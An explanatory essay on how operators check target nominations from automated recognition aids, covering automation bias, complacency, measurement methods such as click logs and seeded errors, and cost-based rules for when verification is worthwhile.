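# How operators check an automated aid's target recommendations

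## What checking a target recommendation involves

An automated target-recognition aid is software that detects, classifies or ranks possible targets in sensor data and shows the results to a human operator. Each recommendation, or target nomination, identifies an object as a target, and the operator can accept or reject it. Before deciding, the operator can verify (or check) the recommendation against the raw imagery, which is the video, photograph or other sensor picture the aid used, or against another source. Engineering psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Their work is relevant to a current dispute about weapons, over whether people examine a machine's nominations before approving them.

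Suppose an operator supervises four surveillance drones from one console. Three are searching farmland. The fourth passes over a road, and the aid draws a box around a truck beside a barn and labels it a missile launcher. The operator can accept or reject the label immediately, open the image behind it, or call up a second sensor, such as a thermal camera. Opening the image takes perhaps ten seconds, during which nobody is watching the other three feeds. Suppose the truck is actually a flatbed carrying irrigation pipe. To correct the error, the operator has to decide to check, choose sources, look at them, compare what they show with the label, and then decide what to do, and a failure at any of these five steps can leave the error uncorrected.

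### The five steps

The operator decides whether to check before having any evidence beyond the label. Some aids require the operator to look. The undersea-threat aid described in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, for example, only highlights regions that probably contain a target, so the operator has to look to find out what the object is. When an aid names the object, looking is optional, and an operator who accepts at once has approved the truck without anyone having seen it. Whether that is a fault depends on how often the aid is wrong and what acceptance leads to. A ten-second check may be too long if accepting only sends the drone on a closer pass, but very short if it leads to a strike.

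Choosing sources is a separate step because an operator can check something and still not check enough. The necessary information is the smallest set of sources that shows whether a recommendation is right. For the pipe truck, one sharp photograph might be enough. An operator who instead opens a wide view in which the truck is a few pixels long has checked the recommendation but still can't tell whether it is right. Researchers use the term "information sampling" for which sources an operator opens, how many, and for how long.

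An operator can open the right image and still fail to check it. They may open it out of habit and only glance at it while monitoring the other drones. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which operators keep opening sources as usual but stop processing what the sources contain.

Comparing the object with the label is hard because the label has already suggested an interpretation. A long tube on a truck bed could be a launcher or a pipe, so an operator who looks only for features that fit "launcher" will find some even if the label is wrong. The operator also has to look for evidence against the label, such as the absence of jacks to steady the vehicle or of a mechanism to raise the tube.

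In the last step, deciding, the operator may see that the load looks like pipe but accept the launcher label anyway, assuming the software has probably detected something a person would miss. An operator can also misread a blurred picture and reject a correct nomination, so checking can add errors as well as remove them. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. An operator who rejects the launcher label has detected an error, but may still not know what the truck is or why the aid marked it.

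The best reason to separate these steps is that people fail at different ones. Reichenbach and her co-authors had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on the raw readings to see them, which recorded what each person had opened. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 participants followed it. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed, while the other five had. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five appeared to have checked them with little or no awareness of what they showed. The explanation many people would think of first, that the operator saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, could therefore account for only one of the 11.

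Eleven people is a small sample for estimating proportions, and a participant who could not report a reading may have taken it in and then forgotten it. But the same researchers had seen this pattern in earlier experiments with the same kind of task, where up to half of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to refute it.

In practice, checking is less orderly than this sequence. A practised analyst may look and compare in a single glance, and an operator who finds the picture ambiguous goes back and opens another source.

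### Errors when the aid speaks up and when it is silent

An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation makes a commission error. A wrong recommendation that an experimenter plants to test whether the operator catches it is called a seeded error. An operator who misses something because the aid did not flag it makes an omission error. For example, the aid may fail to flag a real launcher under the trees a mile up the road, and the operator may never search that feed. Verifying recommendations cannot prevent omission errors, because the aid has made no recommendation to verify. The operator can guard against them only by searching the raw imagery unprompted, which is the work the aid was supposed to save.

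Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, includes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students did tasks like an airline pilot's: they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button at points along a route. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

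The experimenters had told these students that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right. The students estimated that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94, so an inflated opinion of its accuracy cannot easily explain why they followed it. The gauges were in plain view on the same screen, but Skitka scored a commission error from the button press alone, so the results cannot show at which step the students went wrong. A student who never looked at the gauge would get the same score as one who read it correctly and obeyed the aid anyway.

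Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance from reliance, two terms that describe behaviour without calling it a mistake. Compliance is acting on an alert, as when the aid marks the truck and the operator treats it as a launcher. Reliance is doing nothing because the aid is silent. Complying with a wrong alert produces a commission error, and relying on the aid's silence when it has missed a target produces an omission error. The same operator's compliance and reliance can differ. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) describes how operators comply less as false alarms become more frequent (the "cry-wolf" phenomenon) and rely less as misses become more frequent.

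According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, these terms are attractive because they refer only to observable behaviour and assume nothing about the operator's state of mind. This is also their weakness for studying checking, because an operator who accepts a recommendation after a minute's careful comparison and one who accepts it by reflex have both complied.

How far an operator ought to comply with an aid's recommendations depends on the aid's predictive value, which is the probability that an object it marks as a target is one. This is easy to confuse with reliability, the share of all the aid's outputs that are correct, including the times when it rightly leaves an object unmarked. Suppose the aid examines 1,010 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. It marks 9 of the 10 as launchers, and wrongly marks 50 of the other 1,000. It has classified 959 vehicles correctly,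 so it is about 95 percent reliable. But only 9 of the 59 vehicles it marked are launchers, so its predictive value is about 15 percent. An operator who accepts every recommendation because the aid is 95 percent reliable will be wrong 50 times out of 59.

The example is invented, but the direction of the gap follows from how engineers set up these systems when targets are rare. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied the detection of mines in sonar images in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They note that designers give target-recognition systems a liberal criterion, so that the systems mark doubtful objects rather than risk missing a real target. This produces more false alarms, which the operator has to catch.

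### What an operator can settle from an image

The pipe truck is an easy case because the fact in dispute is visible. An operator can usually tell what kind of object something is from a sharp enough picture, so raw imagery is good for catching classification mistakes. But the operator is looking at the same picture the aid used, so a flaw in the picture misleads both of them. A plywood decoy built to look like a launcher from above will look like one to a person too. A second sensor helps to the extent that it fails in different ways. For example, a thermal sensor can show that a decoy has no warm engine, but a real launcher that has been parked all night won't have one either.

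Suppose the aid nominates a building because a database entry lists it as a command post. The operator opens the image and sees a three-storey concrete block at the right coordinates, as the entry describes. This confirms that the building exists and stands where the database puts it, but not that it is still a command post. The image would match the entry equally well if the headquarters staff had left a year ago and a clinic had moved in. Sometimes a clue is visible, such as ambulances in the yard, but a clinic may have none in view when the drone passes, so an operator who sees none has learned very little.

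In this case the operator needs information that is not in the image, such as the date of the entry, a recent report from someone who knows the street, or a record of who occupies the place now. An operator could study every detail of the image for five minutes without testing anything that was in doubt. So opening the imagery, or even looking at it for a long time, is evidence of verification only where the imagery could have shown the recommendation to be wrong. In a laboratory simulation, the designers decide in advance what information is necessary and can count how much of it a participant opened. Someone reviewing a real target may have no such list, and the source that would settle the question may not be available at the console.

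### Where "complacency" and "automation bias" come from

Complacency is the older idea, and it originally concerned monitoring rather than recommendations. The standard example is a pilot who trusts the autopilot so fully that he stops watching it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented their results as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. They also found that the problem went away when monitoring was the participants' only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The operator with four drones has other tasks besides monitoring.

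*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that definitions of complacency generally agree on three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some normative rate, and performs badly as a result. The last element is awkward because it makes complacency depend on luck. Two operators who skip the same checks would differ in complacency only because one happened to meet a faulty recommendation. A cleaner definition is that an operator is complacent when he or she checks a system less than its known chance of failure warrants, whether or not anything goes wrong. Applying this definition still requires working out how much checking is warranted, since a low rate of checking does not by itself establish complacency.

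The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced automation bias into the research literature in the mid-1990s, in work on aids that tell people what to do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, apply the term to errors people make when they use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people use the aid's output as a mental shortcut instead of searching for evidence and weighing it themselves. Checking was part of the idea from the start, and the work's two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, treated verification of the aid as a separate outcome from errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues kept the same definition in a later study in which pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated scenarios.

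Skitka defines a commission error as following an automated directive either "at the expense of verifying it against other available information" or in spite of contrary indications. Combining these two rather different failings in one definition has caused trouble since. Reichenbach and her co-authors argue that only the disregard of contrary evidence is a decision bias in the strict sense. A person who follows the aid without checking other information has withdrawn attention, much like a pilot who has stopped watching the autopilot. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reaches a similar view from a review of the wider literature, treating complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

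Policy writers now use the term "automation bias" more broadly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition is adequate for discussing accidents, but it no longer mentions information seeking. An analyst can therefore apply it to any operator who accepted too many bad recommendations, without knowing whether the operator opened the evidence.

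The charge of "rubber-stamping", which recurs in reports from military operations, is stronger than any of these terms. It means that the operator would have approved the recommendation whatever the evidence showed. The speed of an approval doesn't show whether this happened. An operator may approve a target quickly because a single glance was enough to tell a launcher from a load of pipe, and would have rejected the pipe. Another may open every source and still be rubber-stamping, if they would have approved the target anyway.

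## How checking is measured

The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that operators accept, is the easiest record to collect when testing a charge of rubber-stamping. A very high rate does not by itself prove that operators aren't checking the recommendations.

### Acceptance rates

Suppose an aid issues 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right. Every output of this aid is a recommendation, so its reliability and predictive value are equal. An operator who never checks accepts all 100, while one who checks every recommendation perfectly accepts 95. Their acceptance counts differ by only five, even though one checks everything and the other nothing. If the aid is right 99 times in 100, the counts differ by one.

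An operator who checks perfectly can have the same acceptance rate as one who accepts everything without checking. If each recommendation has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 37 percent of batches of 100 contain no wrong recommendations, and the perfect checker accepts everything in those batches too. An acceptance rate of 95 percent does not show that an operator checks well either. An operator who rejects every twentieth recommendation without opening any of them has the same rate, and catches on average one wrong recommendation in twenty.

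The rate is more informative when the aid is often wrong. Of the 59 vehicles marked as launchers in the earlier example, only 9 were launchers. A perfect checker would accept 9, so an operator who accepted 55 was either not checking or checking very badly. An accurate aid is the kind most likely to make an operator complacent, but with such an aid the rate gives almost no information about whether the operator is checking.

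According to *A new task format for investigating information search and organization*, people's choices can identify their decision strategy on items where different strategies predict different choices. Operators who check the aid's recommendations and those who don't will both accept a correct one, so only their responses to wrong recommendations can show who checked.

### Seeded errors

Experimenters plant a wrong recommendation and record whether the operator accepts it. They also have to count how many correct recommendations the operator rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

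The planted error has to be one that a person could catch. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with the simulated spacecraft life-support system, the second of which is the 88-student experiment already described. In the first, 14 students worked without any aid, and 13 of them correctly diagnosed the fault that the aid misdiagnosed for the other students. Without that comparison, researchers could not rule out that students accepted the wrong diagnosis because the fault was too hard for anyone to diagnose.

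A seeded error is also only one trial, and it takes many trials to establish that somebody checks reliably. Suppose an operator's true miss rate is *m*, and the seeded errors are equally hard and independent of one another. The chance of catching *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*) to the power *n*. The highest miss rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5 percent:

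*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An operator who catches all ten wrong recommendations in a test may still have an underlying miss rate of about 26%.

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest true miss rate still compatible (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 29 | 10 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

A single miss makes a large difference. If the operator catches nine out of ten, the limit rises from 26 to about 39 percent.

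To include 59 errors while keeping the aid 99 percent reliable, an experimenter has to give the operator 5,900 recommendations. A shorter test with the same number of errors makes the aid less reliable, which gives the operator good reason to check more and so changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In the life-support experiment, participants who met one wrong diagnosis at the start checked more thoroughly afterwards than those who had not.

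Half of the participants in that experiment saw only one wrong diagnosis, at the end. Their responses to it were therefore unaffected by earlier wrong diagnoses, but each person provided only one trial. The result estimates what share of a group will accept a first wrong recommendation. It provides very little information about any one member of the group, since a single catch is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 percent.

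### Counting the sources an operator opens

Experimenters can seed errors in the aid's recommendations to test whether operators catch them, but this measures checking only on the rare occasions when the aid is wrong. To observe checking while the aid is right, experimenters need a record of what the operator looks at. They can get one by covering each source of information until the operator asks to see it.

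Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology did this in the life-support simulation, where each click opens a tank level, a flow rate or a graph of recent history for ten seconds. A master alarm lights up when something breaks, and the participant responds by sending a repair order, an instruction to fix a particular fault. From the log of clicks, Manzey and colleagues calculated three measures:

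- Automation verification time is the number of seconds from the appearance of the master alarm to the first repair order, whether or not that order is correct.
- The share of relevant parameters opened is the proportion of all the readings useful for cross-checking the diagnosis that the participant opened.
- The share of necessary parameters opened is the proportion of the readings needed to settle the diagnosis unambiguously that the participant opened.

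The necessary readings are a subset of the relevant ones. Only readings the participant opens between the alarm and the first repair order count toward the necessary share.

The researchers carried out a task analysis to decide which readings are necessary. The simulation has nine possible faults, each with its own pattern of symptoms. For any diagnosis, an analyst can identify which other faults would look similar and which readings would distinguish them. In a simplified example, nitrogen in the cabin is falling and the aid diagnoses a blocked valve. A leak upstream of the valve could also cause the drop. If the valve is blocked, little gas flows and the tank stays full, whereas with a leak the tank empties even though little gas reaches the cabin. The operator needs both the flow rate and the tank level because neither reading alone identifies the fault.

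In the simulation, the simplest faults required two readings, and faults of medium complexity required three or four. For the hardest faults, two readings left two possible diagnoses, so the participant also had to make two adjustments to the system and see how it responded. The score for these faults includes the adjustments, so a participant who opens both readings but makes neither adjustment has completed half the check.

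The difference between relevant and necessary readings affects how checking scores should be interpreted. Suppose a diagnosis has eight relevant readings, of which three are necessary. An operator who opens just those three scores 38 percent on relevant readings and 100 percent on necessary ones. Another who opens five readings but omits one of the necessary three scores higher on relevant readings, at 63 percent, but can't tell whether the aid is right. A fall in the relevant share over a session may therefore mean that operators are learning what to skip. Manzey and colleagues interpreted such a fall this way in their first experiment, where the necessary share held steady.

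Even the necessary share is easy to misread, because it is an average of partial checks. An operator who always opens two of the three necessary readings scores 67 percent without ever completing a check. A group average of 90 percent could come from nine people who check everything and one who checks nothing, or from ten who each leave a little out, and these two groups would need different remedies.

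Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same approach to score verification from 0, for no attempt to check, to 1, for a complete check. They also measured monitoring when the aid gave no diagnosis, by counting clicks per minute in the last two minutes before each fault. This captures the unprompted monitoring that guards against omission errors. But without a diagnosis to verify, there is no set of necessary checks to compare the clicks with. Researchers can therefore use the count to compare how much groups monitor, but not to judge whether any group monitors enough.

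A click log records when a source was on the screen, but not whether the participant read it or why they opened it. A participant may open an oxygen reading to keep the cabin habitable rather than to test the diagnosis. Because the display lasts ten seconds, the log also does not show how long the participant looked. The web-based version of the technique used for *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* measures this better, because each box opens when the mouse moves over it and closes when the mouse leaves, which gives a duration for every visit.

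The task analysis also depends on a closed list of possible faults, which exists for the simulation but not for real target nominations. An experimenter can still define the necessary information for errors planted in target nominations, but the score then applies only to errors of those kinds.

### Gaze on the raw imagery

An eye tracker records where a person's eyes point and for how long. It can capture looks at sources that are already in view, which a click log misses, and it requires no extra action from the operator. *Exploring Critical Eye-Tracking Metrics for Identifying Cognitive Strategies* states that mouse movements are intentional and may miss spontaneous parts of a person's thinking, while recording the eyes does not interfere with how the person responds.

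Gaze data are harder to interpret when the source is a picture than when each reading has its own place on the screen, as in the life-support simulation. An aid for target recognition often draws its box and label over the raw imagery, so an operator looking at the truck may be studying the load or reading the word "launcher". Even a precise tracker may not distinguish the two if the label is close to the object. An experimenter can reduce the problem by putting the label elsewhere on the screen or showing the unmarked image in a separate window. Total gaze time for the whole image window is a much weaker measure, since an operator can look at the picture for ten seconds without looking at the part that shows jacks or a lifting mechanism.

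Operators can look at something without taking it in. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their automation's mode and still made errors about the mode. People can also notice some things, such as movement or a change of colour, without looking straight at them. Gaze is therefore best for establishing that an operator did not examine fine detail, because a person whose eyes never came near a small object in a large image can't have read its features.

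Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, combined eye tracking with covered information sources. Information appears when the participant's eyes reach it instead of when a mouse does. This keeps the main advantage of covered sources, a clear record of what the person could have read at each moment, without requiring a click.

### Time to acceptance

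Time is the easiest measure to collect, and many computer systems record it anyway. The interval starts when the recommendation appears and ends when the operator acts on it, but researchers choose different end points. Manzey and colleagues ended the interval at the first repair order in their first experiment. Reichenbach and colleagues, in their account of the second experiment, ended it when the participant confirmed or vetoed the diagnosis.

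The choice of measure can affect the result. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found shorter verification times with the most automated aid than with the least automated one, and took this as a sign of less checking. But the most automated aid sent the repair order itself once the participant agreed, whereas the others required the participant to select it from a menu. Some of the difference may therefore have been time spent on the menu. Participants also had to record a carbon dioxide value every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so any interval might include work unrelated to the diagnosis.

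Short times are ambiguous. A fast response may come from careless exploration of the information or from an efficient strategy that the person has mastered, according to *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, which examines how people learn to play strategic games.

A short response time can sometimes show that an operator did not check a recommendation. If an image takes ten seconds to load and the operator accepts after three, the operator did not use that image. An operator who accepts after a minute may have spent that minute on another feed, so a long response time does not prove that they checked. To rule out checking from response time, an investigator has to know how long the quickest adequate check takes and whether the operator had already seen the evidence before the recommendation appeared.

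Dividing checking time by the amount of information opened gives a somewhat better measure. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not. Slowing down suggests that a person has noticed a conflict. This comparison was the experiment's first hint that some participants were opening readings without taking them in, and the researchers designed their second experiment partly to test that possibility.

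### Questions straight after the decision

After participants had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, which was wrong, the experimenters asked them which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another. They compared the answers with the click log. They sorted the participants who had accepted the wrong diagnosis into those who had checked incompletely, those who had looked at the readings without taking them in, and those who had disregarded a contradiction they could report.

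Even people who check well don't always remember what they checked. Of the 77 participants who correctly rejected the wrong diagnosis, 4 (about 5 percent) could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. The same was true of 4 of the 5 participants who had opened everything but still accepted the diagnosis. The difference is large, but the second group is tiny.

The 77 are not an ideal comparison group because they had noticed that something was wrong, and people tend to remember a surprise. A participant who took in a reading at a glance and saw no conflict would have had less reason to remember it a moment later. Some of the gap in recall could therefore be a result of missing the contradiction rather than evidence of why participants missed it.

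The wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Three of the four participants with faulty recall reported a standard nitrogen flow, which they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. The flow had actually been much lower. They may have misread the display because they expected it to agree with the aid, or they may have taken in almost nothing and inferred an answer from the diagnosis when the experimenter asked. Either way they missed the contradiction, but the first would be a failure of comparison and the second a failure of attention, and the questionnaire can't distinguish them.

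This method also works properly only once per person, because after the first round of questions a participant knows that the experimenter may ask again and has a reason to memorise the readings.

### Whether measurement changes the checking

The usual objection to covered sources is that they take more effort to look at. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* gives this as a reason for using eye tracking, since uncovering information with a mouse can take more effort and change how people process what they find. An operator who would have glanced at an open display may not bother to click, in which case click logs underestimate how much people would check when everything is in view.

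Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* compared eye tracking with Mouselab, a program that covers information until the user moves the mouse to it, while people chose between mobile phones. The two methods produced only minor differences in how people searched and how they described their strategies. This is reassuring about Mouselab in general, but choosing a phone is unlike handling an alarm while doing two other tasks, when even a little extra effort could matter.

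Many operators have to open their sources to check them. The drone operator in the earlier example sees a label and has to call up the image, so a display that showed the image automatically would misrepresent the job. But the delay in an experiment may not match the delay at work. A click in the laboratory takes about a second, while an image from a busy drone may take ten. The percentage of sources that participants open in a simulation therefore doesn't generalize to another console. Comparisons between groups who faced the same delay are more reliable.

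The other objection is that people may check more when they know someone is recording them. The Berlin experiments encouraged checking, since the experimenters told participants that the aid was imperfect and warned them to check each diagnosis. In the second experiment, they hid the question about trust in the aid among 18 questions covering every part of the system, and they told all groups to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could anticipate the end. These steps disguised the interest in trust and the timing of the last failure, but participants still knew that they were supposed to check.

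If being watched and warned makes operators check more, the failures in these experiments are more significant, because they happened under conditions that favoured checking. For the same reason, the high rates of checking are weaker evidence about an ordinary shift, when the last warning may have been months ago.

The instruction to check may also have affected how participants failed. According to Manzey and colleagues, the participants who looked at the readings without taking them in kept cross-checking, as they had been trained to, but were no longer attending to the task. Without that training, some of them might not have opened the readings at all, and the experimenters would have classed them as incomplete checkers.

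## When a check is worth its cost

A click log can show that an operator opened 60 percent of the necessary readings, but not whether that was enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an investigator can call an operator complacent only after working out how often an ideal operator would have looked, and showing that this one looked less often. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone with several displays to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a page by an aviation consultancy, quotes their objection that the usual practice of calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor design.

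### Optimal sampling

The theory of how often to look comes from work on instrument panels. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) assume that an observer grows less certain of a gauge's reading once he looks away, because the needle moves and he forgets what he saw. He looks again when his uncertainty passes a critical level. To know the reading at every moment, he must look at least twice in the time the needle takes to complete its fastest full swing. If that swing takes ten seconds, he must look at least every five seconds.

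Each look takes time, and a precise reading takes longer than a rough one. The share of the observer's time that one gauge uses up is

*T* = 2*w* × (*K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*)

where *w* is the highest frequency of the needle's movement, *A* the typical size of the movement, *E* the reading error the observer can tolerate, *K* the time needed to take in one bit of information, and *C* a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling on the gauge. Adding up *T* over all the gauges gives the observer's workload. If the total is more than 1, nobody can keep up, however conscientious they are.

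Even when the total is below 1, two gauges will sometimes need a look at the same time, and one has to wait. Senders and colleagues therefore treat the gauges as a queue, which lets an analyst estimate how often an observer will miss an event while properly attending to something else. An observer with a single gauge and no distractions is almost certain to detect an event. This fits Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task.

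Most real observers only want to know whether a reading is still within limits, which Senders and colleagues call "check-reading". This is easier than following the reading from moment to moment, and the rule of looking at twice the needle's frequency no longer holds in general. Looking carries some penalty, and so does a value outside its limits. Together the two penalties set a threshold probability, and the observer should look once the chance of an out-of-limits value exceeds it.

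Checking an aid's recommendations resembles check-reading an instrument. The same threshold for looking applies, because the operator weighs the effort of looking against the chance that something is wrong and how much harm it would do. The rule of sampling at twice a signal's frequency doesn't apply, because a label on a truck doesn't drift like a needle and the next label concerns a different object.

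People sometimes look more often than such standards require. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and choose how far ahead each prediction should run. Each sample and each error had a cost. Participants tended to avoid long intervals even when the best strategy called for them. Sheridan and Rouse also calculated which costs and other settings would have made each person's behaviour most nearly optimal. This calculation is useful for describing behaviour, but using it to excuse behaviour is risky because an analyst who can choose the costs afterwards can make a great deal of careless checking look sensible.

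Automation-induced complacency has had one direct test of this kind. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a cost model to existing data from a flight simulation in which automation handled one of several tasks. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more "expensive" way than the model recommends, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. In the model, the best sampling strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. A threshold can produce this result, even though a more reliable system would be expected to need less watching. If looking takes so little effort that it is worthwhile at both 99 and 90 percent reliability, the best strategy is to look in both cases.

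### A rule for one recommendation

Take the operator with four drones, who has just seen the launcher label appear on the truck. Let *p* be the chance that the label is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong label and *c* the cost of checking. Accepting at once has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Checking costs *c* for certain, and the operator still accepts a wrong label if the check fails to expose it, which adds *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

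*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The simplest common unit for the four quantities is the check itself. If a check takes ten seconds away from the other feeds, then *c* = 1 and a loss of 100 is equivalent to about 17 minutes of the operator's attention. Sending the drone on a pointless closer pass might be a loss of that size. With *d* at 0.8, the check is then worthwhile if the label has more than a 1.25 percent chance of being wrong. If acceptance leads to a strike, *L* is the death of the truck's driver, and few people would put a figure on that in seconds. Even if *L* were a million, which is surely too low, the check would be worthwhile unless the chance of error was below one in 800,000.

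But a check that reveals nothing isn't worth doing, even when *L* is large. For the building nominated from an old database entry, *d* for opening the photograph is close to zero. The operator would do better to look for the date of the entry, even if finding it takes ten times as long.

So far the rule ignores the errors that checking adds. If *r* is the chance that a check leads to the rejection of a correct recommendation, and *M* is the loss from missing a real target, the condition becomes

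*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *M*

Suppose the aid is wrong 5 percent of the time, *d* is 0.8 and *L* is 100, so that a check prevents an average loss of 4 units. If operators wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct labels they check, and missing a launcher is a loss of 50, the right-hand side is about 3.4 and checking is still worthwhile. If missing a launcher is a loss of 100, the right-hand side is about 5.8 and checking is not worthwhile. The added term matters most when the aid is very accurate, because nearly every recommendation is then correct, and checking a correct recommendation can only introduce an error. A sharper picture may help, as may an instruction to reject only on clear evidence, although that instruction usually lowers *d* as well as *r*.

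### Estimating the chance of error

An operator who knows how the aid performs in tests and how common targets are can calculate *p* before seeing any recommendations. Suppose the aid marks 90 percent of real targets and 5 percent of other objects. If 1 object in 10 is a target, then among 1,000 objects it marks 90 of the 100 targets and 45 of the 900 others, so its predictive value is 90 out of 135, or 67 percent. If only about 1 object in 100 is a target, as in the earlier example of the 1,010 vehicles, the predictive value falls to 15 percent.

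For the operator, *p* is therefore 33 percent in the first setting, where a tenth of the objects are targets, and 85 percent in the second, where a hundredth are. With *d* at 0.8 and *L* at 100, a check is worth about 27 units in the first setting and 68 in the second, against a cost of 1. At these values, accepting recommendations unchecked would make sense only if engineers cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 20 to roughly 1 in 800 in the first setting and about 1 in 8,700 in the second.

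When *p* is as high as 85 percent, accepting every recommendation is a poor default, and the operator could instead reject them all without looking. Suppose both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 100 units, and operators wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct labels they check. The average loss per recommendation is then about 85 units for blanket acceptance, 19 for checking and 15 for blanket rejection. Rejecting everything is the best choice in this case, so the aid has no use. If missing a launcher is three times as bad as accepting a false one, checking becomes the best choice, with an average loss of about 20 units compared with 46 for blanket rejection.

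Often the operator has no trustworthy test figures and has to judge the aid by its record. A standard method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *n* correct recommendations and no errors, the expected error rate is 1/(*n* + 2). The table shows the value of the next check when *d* is 0.8 and the cost is 1.

| Correct recommendations so far | Expected error rate | Value of a check if *L* = 100 | Value of a check if *L* = 1,000 |
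|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 percent | 3.6 | 36 |
| 78 | 1.25 percent | 1.0 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.5 percent | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 798 | 0.125 percent | 0.1 | 1.0 |

After an aid has been right 200 times, an operator who risks only a wasted pass has good reason to stop checking, while one who risks ten times as much should continue. Two operators with the same aid, the same record and the same click logs could therefore differ in whether they are checking enough. Experimenters observe that operators check less as an aid keeps being right, but this is not in itself evidence that the operators are at fault.

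The uniform prior is crude because it gives a new aid a 50 percent chance of being wrong on its first recommendation, which no army would tolerate in a system it had tested. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows each past recommendation was correct. If he knows only that his own checks found nothing wrong, and those checks miss a fifth of errors, some of those recommendations may have been wrong. Allowing for this raises the break-even point for *L* = 100 from 78 recommendations to about 98.

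### Losses, shifts and lost feedback

The operator who spends the time and effort *c* on a check may not be the person who suffers the loss *L*. Checking may also bring a complaint from a superior about the pace, while most of the harm from accepting a wrong label falls on whoever is near the truck. Suppose the full loss is 1,000 but the part he expects to feel himself, such as a reprimand, is worth 50. It is then rational in the narrow sense for him to stop checking after 38 successes, although he should continue until 798 if everyone's losses are counted. The organisation can get him to check for longer by making him answer for errors, or by making checks quicker or easier.

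The formula for experience also assumes a constant error rate. Two hundred correct labels over farmland are weak evidence of how the aid will do over a town, and an enemy who learns what the aid looks for will build decoys to match. If the labels all concerned the same kind of truck in the same light, they amount to far fewer than 200 separate tests. One simple safeguard is for the operator to count only recent experience, such as the last 50 recommendations. His estimate of the error rate then never falls below 1 in 52, or 1.9 percent. With *L* at 100, a check is always worth at least 1.5 units, so he never has reason to stop checking.

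Operators also learn how reliable the aid is by checking it, which the rule leaves out because it values a check only for the error it might catch now. An operator who stops checking stops seeing the aid's errors. If many operators use an aid that is wrong 2 percent of the time, often enough to justify checking when *L* is 100, about a fifth of them will see 78 correct recommendations in a row by luck. If they then stop, and nobody tells them what happened to the objects they approved, they will never discover that they should have kept checking, because no later errors will be added to the record they rely on.

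Occasional checks can reveal that an aid has become less accurate. Suppose a nearly perfect aid starts making errors in 5 percent of its recommendations. An operator who checks every recommendation, and detects 80 percent of the errors checked (*d* = 0.8), finds the first error after about 25 recommendations on average. An operator who checks one in ten at random needs about 250, and the aid will have made 12 or 13 errors by then. That is slow, but an operator who checks none may never find out. Random selection matters because an operator who checks only suspicious-looking recommendations will learn little about errors that look convincing.

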